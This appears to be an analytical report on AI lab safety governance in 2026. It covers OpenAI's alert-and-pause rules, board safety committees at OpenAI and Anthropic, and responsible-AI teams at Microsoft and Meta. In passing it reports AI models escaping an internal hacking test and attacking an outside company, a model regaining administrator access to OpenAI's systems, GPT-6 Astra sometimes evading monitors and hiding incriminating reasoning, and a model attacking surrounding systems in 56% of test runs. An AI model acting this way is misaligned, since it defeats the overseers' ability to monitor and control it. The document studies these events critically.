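OpenAI's system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

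On June 27 the responders knew that the alarm was real and let the test run on. Under the new rule, a highest-priority alarm would have led to a pause unless they could show that it was false. This lets responders pause a run without having to persuade a manager. The rule is still an expectation that OpenAI set for itself, and the company has not described any case in which responders used it. On August 26 OpenAI said it was also writing clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart, but it did not publish them.

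The monitoring also has a weakness that better coverage cannot fix, which is that the model can sometimes evade it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the company was extending its monitoring as its newest model became harder to monitor, so it could follow the rule fully and still miss the behavior the rule is meant to catch.

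Some evidence suggests that the safeguards themselves improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that protect its public version, tried to attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, which used prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed and ran these tests. It also credits research that began long before the summer, so the pause explains only part of the improvement. The company says it delayed Astra's release, but it never published the original date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

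### Why OpenAI paused

The written framework is the best explanation for the August 7 decision. OpenAI cited it, and Forlini reports that it committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it developed further safeguards. Anthropic is a rough comparison. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic once made a similar pledge but weakened it in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, according to Not For Private Gain. Yet after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behavior that might call for such a pause. This compares only two companies, and OpenAI's incident was more serious,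 but the difference is what one would expect if a written commitment mattered.

The framework explains the two-week training pause less well. OpenAI has not published the pause's dates, but on August 18 it described the pause as finished, so it must have begun by about August 4. The formal finding on Astra came on the night of August 6, too late to have started the pause. On August 5, an OpenAI engineer had already said at the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Early results on Astra may have been circulating by then, since OpenAI said its tests had taken place over "the past few days".

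That leaves the shock of the attack as the most likely trigger. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its training systems. In August it had been more guarded, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had added urgency. The attack and the finding on Astra were also connected. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack, but it disclosed in its technical report that a separate model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Anyone at the company who knew this had reason to worry about Astra before the formal tests were complete.

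Outside scrutiny grew quickly in the same weeks. On August 3 the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks. By August 10 members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Representative Ted Lieu's office. Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

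OpenAI blocked ExploitGym two weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that decision. The letter also contained no request for a pause in training. Outside pressure could have made the pause longer or encouraged OpenAI to publicize it. But most of this pressure was a response to the attack, so its effect is nearly impossible to measure separately from the attack's.

The merger may have made a pause easier to arrange. One executive now oversaw both the people who wanted time for safeguards and the people who wanted to train, so fewer leaders had to agree. Stopping training also fits Mark Chen's promise that safety would have an earlier role. But an attack on another company would probably have forced some pause under the old structure too. The board's safety committee had also gotten releases delayed before the merger. OpenAI has not credited the merger with any of the decisions.

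OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and this is the most interesting evidence in favor of the merger. The July emergency is a weaker explanation for this decision, because by late September OpenAI had restarted its largest run and released the previous model. The decision counts against the critics' prediction that a safety organization inside research would lose the leverage to block a product. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed who had objected, since researchers unhappy with the model could have made the same decision without any pressure from safety staff.

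### Safeguards written after the model

OpenAI's framework required the company to stop work at the Critical level but did not specify which safeguards would allow it to continue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to update the document before any model reached that level. Instead, the company designated Astra as Critical, restarted its largest training run and prepared a release while the April 2025 version was still in force. The framework itself required a review at least once a year. In the campaign's view, OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them.

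The halt also covered only the Astra work that did not meet OpenAI's new controls. The campaign reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop further development of a Critical model. Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical.

The halt was meant to allow time for better safeguards, and OpenAI used the time that way. Engineers can also design better protections for a model they have tested than for one that does not exist yet. But a company that writes the standard while a nearly finished model awaits release already knows what that model can pass. If OpenAI had written the standard in advance, the model could have unexpectedly failed it.

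The campaign's other complaint concerns a second document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, known as SB 53, and with a European code of practice. A company that breaks its own framework of this kind faces penalties under the California law. According to the campaign, the new document is narrower than the Preparedness Framework in several ways:

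- It does not include the commitment to stop developing a model at the Critical level.
- It says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, where the older document commits the company to work with third parties on tests.
- It does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging thresholds and safeguards.
- It largely covers models released to outside users, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use.

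The document backed by legal penalties therefore omits the commitment that best explains the August 7 decision. It also mostly leaves out internal models, although the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework and add its new safeguards to it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and made a broader criticism in an Atlantic essay explaining why, which was online by October 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its guardrails. Robinson wrote that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that these grow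 as systems become more capable.

The essay proposed running AI companies more like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). It called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

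David Robinson's verdict on the culture is the opinion of one well-placed person. OpenAI's own dates for the summer's events fit the argument about trial and error well. OpenAI extended monitoring to its hacking tests after models escaped from one, and told responders to pause by default after responders had let a test continue. Both changes are improvements, but OpenAI made them only after another company had suffered the damage. The dates also suggest that reporting lines were not the main problem, since a merged safety and research organization can work by trial and error just as separate ones can.

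### The October dismissals

On October 1, two days before the first reports of David Robinson's resignation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The exact date of the dismissals is not public. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not identify the information. The reports did not connect the dismissals with Robinson's resignation.

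By October 9 the researchers had responded in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI had publicly defended itself. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. Korbak said the company's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

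The accounts differ most over motive, and both could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to inform an outside evaluator can still break a rule about what to send and how, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Deciding between the accounts would require the policy, the messages and some knowledge of how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is public.

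The dismissals could affect oversight whoever was right. Outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. In August the attorneys general had demanded that no employee suffer for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activities, but it is unclear whether the researchers' contacts with METR would qualify.

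OpenAI also lost specialists in monitoring AI systems. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep these systems monitorable. A month before the dismissals became public, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

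## Board-level safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's safety teams answer to its managers, who answer to directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body at or above board level to protect their public missions from commercial pressure. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model, and its chair has testified that it delayed several. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects company directors, and appointments appear to be the only decisions that outsiders can confidently trace to it.

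### From giving advice to holding back models

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, about two weeks after Sutskever and Leike announced their departures. According to OpenAI (2024), it was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, with the first due in 90 days. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee. The other founding members were Altman and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

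This first version of the committee looked weak because it could only advise, and its members included Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Leike's criticism of OpenAI's leaders could draw scrutiny to Altman's seat.

Within four months the committee had changed considerably, though it kept its name. On September 15, 2024, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit defined the committee's authority in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not published. Altman left the committee that year, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described a panel of four with the authority to halt a release, a stronger body than the founding announcement had suggested.

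### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to separate them, leaving the company to run the business and the nonprofit to pursue charitable work in areas such as health and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that this would have given the nonprofit no more power over the company than any minority shareholder. The safety committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, so it could have lost its authority over releases.

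The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose as well as stockholders' interests. The commitments the attorneys general obtained are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

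Under both agreements, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore halt a model that satisfies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This helps with the gap between means and ends, because the committee can object to a danger that the written tests miss.

The committee remains part of the nonprofit, while a separate corporation builds and sells the models. The memorandum requires a contract between the two that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to give California's attorney general a copy of the contract but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which actions count as safety and security, or what happens if the corporation and the committee disagree about that.

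The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. This rule covers the company's whole board as well as the committee. It is hard to enforce because a director who wants to release a model early for commercial reasons can usually also argue that an early release serves humanity.

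The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. This protects the chair from investors, because two-thirds of the company's shareholders can dismiss company directors, though no more than a third of them within twelve months, but cannot dismiss someone who is not a company director. Kolter, the chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. But he cannot vote at these meetings, including on matters outside the committee's authority.

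Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to remove. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, a state court can settle disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Compared with OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, the agreements prevented a large loss of oversight capacity.

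The nonprofit still has a financial interest in the company's growth. It received shares worth about $130 billion and will receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this incentive could bias the committee toward growth when caution would serve the public better.

### What the committee did with its power

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required a safeguard, because its proceedings were confidential. There was no public record of the committee using either power.

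Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, had sued over its move toward a more conventional for-profit structure. In the transcript passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this had delayed models too. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

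Kolter's testimony about a delayed release is the best public evidence that a board-level body has changed what an AI company did. Kolter was in a position to know about the delay but was not a neutral witness, since the testimony helped OpenAI against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. However, false testimony would have carried legal risk. Not For Private Gain, which has strong reason to look for weaknesses in the account, also accepts it and rates OpenAI as compliant on the halt power.

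The delays caused by questions may be more informative than the two formal requests. If asking for data can delay a model, staff must be waiting for the committee's review before they release it. That would be unlikely if the review were a formality after the decision had been made.

The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge how much the delays mattered. In the published passage, Kolter did not identify the models, give the dates or length of the delays, or explain what engineers changed in the meantime. His description would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. The number of models that passed without delay is also unknown. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that it has never asked them to give up much.

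The public learned of the delays because of a lawsuit. The committee had apparently been using its authority while its chair declined to discuss it.

### Staff, information and the July attack

Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, published its assessment of the restructured company in September 2026. The group called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" in the report, whose signatories come from two advocacy organizations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. One signatory, Encode's general counsel Nathan Calvin, had received a subpoena from OpenAI in connection with the Musk lawsuit. Calvin nevertheless told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

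The group reported no visible sign that this had happened. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its operations, but had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

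Despite the lack of public evidence, the committee could have substantial help from the company's safety staff. The memorandum requires the company to lend employees and technology to the nonprofit free of charge, as far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the company's safety staff report to the managers whose work the committee reviews, and would have to volunteer information that could embarrass those managers. Staff employed by the committee itself could question the company's account without that conflict.

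The board that settles disputes over resources consists almost entirely of the company's own directors. This overlap weakens several of the nonprofit's powers. Its strongest general power is to appoint the company's directors, but most of the people who use that power are appointing themselves. To address this, the agreements provide for annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards which duties they owe to each.

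Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining OpenAI's boards. Not For Private Gain objected that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published about a year after the agreements, adds that D'Angelo, a founding member of the safety committee, owns part of the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. These ties make the company's assurances of independence less convincing, though they don't show that any director decided a safety question for the wrong reason.

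The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different limit. The models that escaped were in an internal test, so the committee had no release to stop. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, and it could have required in advance that such tests be monitored. But its part-time directors could hardly have intervened on June 27, when on-call staff let the test continue, unless someone had alerted them.

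Not For Private Gain says it is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. In September, the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying TechCrunch, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. It also reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. If so, the committee at least allowed Astra's release, though its reasons are not public.

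In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, appealed to the committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* addresses three groups responsible for safety oversight, starting with the committee. The dismissals could affect what the committee hears, because employees who fear losing their jobs for speaking to an evaluator may also hesitate to bring bad news to a director.

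### Two duties after one year

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to slightly reduce the overlap between its boards. Delaware required that at least two of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. OpenAI met the requirement because Christiano would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

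California's wording differs slightly, requiring that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, a new recruit does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap more. But "current" could also mean a director at the deadline, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* counts the duty as met.

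The scorecard's complaint that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards is accurate, but Christiano's appointment probably changed the committee more than the nonprofit's board as a whole. If all the 2025 members stayed, the committee went from having one of its four members outside the company's board to having two of five. It also gained a specialist who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a standard method of training models on human judgments, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

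Christiano is also unlikely to be complacent about the risks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. The statement says that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Because of the appointment, Christiano had to withdraw from all work on OpenAI and all model evaluations at the government's AI testing center, but remained an adviser there.

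The critics behind the scorecard suspect the appointment was a public relations move, since it came during the uproar over the July attack. The Foundation linked it to the commitments made to the attorneys general. Both explanations are plausible. The agreement required OpenAI to find someone by late October, and the attack may have influenced whom it chose and when.

The memorandum also requires OpenAI to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report about a year later. None had appeared by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The report is late by the group's reading, but the memorandum sets no date for the first one, and OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year.

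The missing report could answer many of the open questions about the committee. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had delayed models, what staff and money it had, and when it learned of the incidents that preceded the July attack. The agreement does not require that much detail, and a report could satisfy its wording with examples of useful products. The attorneys general can learn more in private, because the company's senior staff must be available to meet California's office every quarter. But the directors who must be available to that office twice a year come from the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, not the safety committee.

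### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has published a comparable document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and promises a new edition every year. In it, the company assesses its progress under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. The report closes with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as providing "impartial oversight" of how well the company advances its mission. Christiano was one of the Trust's first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

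Anthropic introduced the Trust in September 2023 as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In January 2026, they added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California (Anthropic, 2026).

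The Trust gained its power in stages, which depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust appears to have gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, but its appointees did not become a majority until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its earlier appointees included Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, the cofounder of Netflix, in May 2025.

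If those dates are right, the Trust left part of its power unused for more than a year. The trustees may have been searching carefully for good candidates, satisfied with the existing board, or reluctant to press the company. Outsiders would not be able to tell which.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows. Anthropic said it included this "failsafe" because the Trust was an experiment and might need correction. It did not give the percentages in the announcement, and without them and a list of who holds the voting shares, outsiders cannot tell how few investors and founders would have to agree to a change. OpenAI's committee has a different protection, because its powers rest partly on an agreement with a state official who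 holds no shares in the company.

### The 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their dangers. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened this commitment, arguing that a pause by one developer could backfire if others continued. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do, and introduces regular public reports on risk.

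A change like this is a natural test for a body meant to protect the company's mission. Under the earlier version of the policy, the board of directors had to approve any changes "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees had a right to be heard but could not veto a change. One cannot tell from this rule what they advised or whether the board changed anything in response.

The Trust's appointees were also not yet a majority of the board in February, so they could not have rejected the revision alone. An outsider cannot assume that they wanted to, since a trustee could sincerely accept Anthropic's argument about a pause by a single developer. Trustees who opposed the revision could have used their power over appointments, but that would have been a slow and drastic response to one policy. The revision is therefore little evidence of whether the Trust is independent, though it does show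 that having the Trust was not enough to preserve the original commitment.

### Stopping a release or choosing directors

The power to stop a release lets a safety body act quickly on a single model. Used well, it can allow time to add a safeguard or keep a dangerous product off the market. But by then the company has already trained the model and probably used it internally, and the body's members need to understand that particular model. The power also offers little protection against underfunding of safety research or a gradual weakening of written policy.

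The power to choose directors can affect all of those matters, because a board can replace the chief executive, redirect money and rewrite policies. But this power works slowly and indirectly. Once elected, a director doesn't take orders from the trustees and must weigh stockholders' interests along with the company's public purpose. The Trust can remove a director who disappoints it, but by then the model in question may be on sale. The possibility of removal might still influence directors without leaving any record.

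Anthropic announces the Trust's appointments with names and dates, but outsiders can't tell how the board would have voted with different members. A delayed model usually looks like an ordinary schedule change. Once someone reveals the reason, however, the effect is fairly clear, because the company would otherwise have released the model earlier. Kolter's few sentences of testimony are therefore stronger evidence of an effect than the Trust's public list of appointments.

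This comparison does not show that OpenAI's arrangement is better. OpenAI's nonprofit holds both powers, since it also appoints the company's directors, but nine of the 11 people who exercise them sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company they oversee but have a less direct way to affect it. If a safety decision threatened a very large amount of revenue, OpenAI's committee would have clearer authority to intervene than Anthropic's trustees, but its members would also have more personal reasons not to.

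Both companies could publish better evidence without revealing technical secrets. Once a delayed model is on sale, OpenAI could disclose how long the delay lasted and what safeguards it added during that time. Anthropic could publish the Trust's advice on each change to its safety policy, along with the board's reply. If Anthropic's board had rejected advice, or OpenAI's committee had held back a profitable model for months, outsiders could see how each body performed when safety and commercial interests conflicted.

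## Responsible AI staff moved into product groups at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta moved much of their AI oversight into the product groups, whereas OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust sit above the people who build products. Both companies had central teams for "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on whether AI systems are safe, fair and respectful of people's rights. In 2022 and 2023 they broke up several of these teams and transferred most of the staff, much as OpenAI later did with its safety researchers. Microsoft kept a central office that sets requirements for risky products, while Meta later let product teams make most decisions about risk.

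### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

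A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote Microsoft's rules. One former employee said people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The ethics and society team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm a system might do.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said in the meeting that the pressure from chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". Montgomery refused an employee's request to reconsider and said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its energy going into individual product teams. About five months later, Montgomery told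 the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

The recording is better evidence of motive than a public announcement would be. Montgomery said people were being moved because of pressure for speed, so getting reviewers closer to the engineers was probably not the main aim. The transferred staff may still have done useful work, but Microsoft has not published an account of it.

The team had limited power even before the cut. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, and found that a prompt naming an artist and a medium could produce images nearly indistinguishable from the artist's own work. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before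 launch to address the team's concerns, which could also be true if engineers made some other change. If the employees are right, the team failed to get its main proposals adopted while it was still centralized.

### The central reviews that Microsoft kept

The Office of Responsible AI survived the layoffs, and so did its program for reviewing "sensitive uses" of AI, which dates from 2017. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), employees must report a project to the program if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

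- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause serious physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights

Reviewers then issue requirements for that project, which often go beyond the company's general standard. They therefore hold one part of a decision right, the power to set conditions on a release. Reviews may also end in refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications.

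Most of the daily work happens inside the product divisions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a vice president in each group who is accountable for following the rules, a division lead who runs the process, and "champions" who advise their colleagues. A council led by Kevin Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith, oversees the program. Scott can require a product group to add a safeguard, but he was also one of the two executives whose demands for speed Montgomery had cited when breaking up the ethics and society team.

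The central reviewers' yearly caseload has grown by about half since 2023. They received 300 sensitive-use cases that year, which brought their total since 2019 to just over 900. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,900, with over 450 cases in the year to June 2026. That leaves roughly 550 for the year and a half in between, or about 370 a year. Microsoft also released many more AI products over this period, so the share of risky projects that reached the reviewers could have risen or fallen.

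Microsoft's staff figures are harder to interpret. The company said its responsible AI community grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023. Bloomberg Law reported in *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) that more than half worked on the subject full-time, and that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the community made up at most about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. Microsoft listed the headcount among its key takeaways in 2024, but not in 2025 or 2026.

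Most of the numbers in the yearly reports measure capacity or output. Few of them show that a review changed a product:

| Microsoft's figure | Period | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Over 400 people in the responsible AI community | End of 2023 | Capacity |
| 300 sensitive-use cases | 2023 | Work done |
| More than 450 sensitive-use cases | July 2025 to June 2026 | Work done |
| Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features | July 2025 to June 2026 | Work done, of unknown depth |
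| More than 100 operations by the AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses | 2025 | Work done |
| Problematic images from Microsoft Designer down from 12% to 3.6% | Reported in 2024 | Influence on a product |

The 2,500 reviews probably vary a great deal. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a project, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says it added quality controls to check this sorting. A low-risk feature might pass with little human attention, which could be a sensible use of reviewers' time.

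The Designer figure comes from a test of the company's image generator. NewsGuard, an organization that rates news sources, asked Designer to illustrate prominent false stories about politics and world affairs, and 12% of the 275 resulting images were problematic. Microsoft strengthened its filters, reran the prompts and got 3.6%. This is good evidence that engineers followed up on a problem an outsider had found. But Microsoft ran the second test itself, with prompts its engineers had already seen, so the improvement on new prompts may have been smaller.

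Case studies give further examples of influence. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, its developers left it off by default and blocked drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist approved them. The product team for Copilot's voice feature added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer, so that the system can't mimic a real person. After its review, Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, required users to approve these actions unless they had already authorized them.

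Oversight is supposed to produce changes like these. But Microsoft chose the examples, and careful engineers might have added the same safeguards without a review. The 2024 and 2026 reports give the number of sensitive-use cases submitted, but none of the three reports' sections on the program says how many cases reviewers refused, delayed or sent back. Reviewers can also miss flaws. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed this one and says it found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

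### Meta's dispersed team

Meta closed two teams of this kind in 14 months. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics experts who helped product groups anticipate harm. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta planned to reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job.

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the Generative AI division, a product group formed nine months earlier, and others moved to AI infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). The team had already lost people to layoffs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, so its capacity had fallen before the reorganization.

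Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the team's former members would keep supporting such work across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Almost all the public evidence on the team's dispersal consists of such statements. Meta has not released anything like Microsoft's yearly case numbers for the team, so outsiders cannot compare what its members reviewed before and after the move.

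### Handing risk decisions to product teams

Much more is known about a change Meta made in 2025, because NPR obtained internal documents. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. In these assessments, Meta checked whether new features and algorithm changes on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content.

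Under the old process, product teams could not release an update to billions of users until human assessors had approved it. Under the new one, a team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

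Before this change, human assessors could hold back a launch, but now the people who wanted to launch would in most cases judge whether they were ready. An outsider who looked only at the share of launches examined would miss the change, because that figure could remain at 100% as long as every project still got some kind of assessment.

Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, told employees that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, and it is hard to describe all of these as low-risk.

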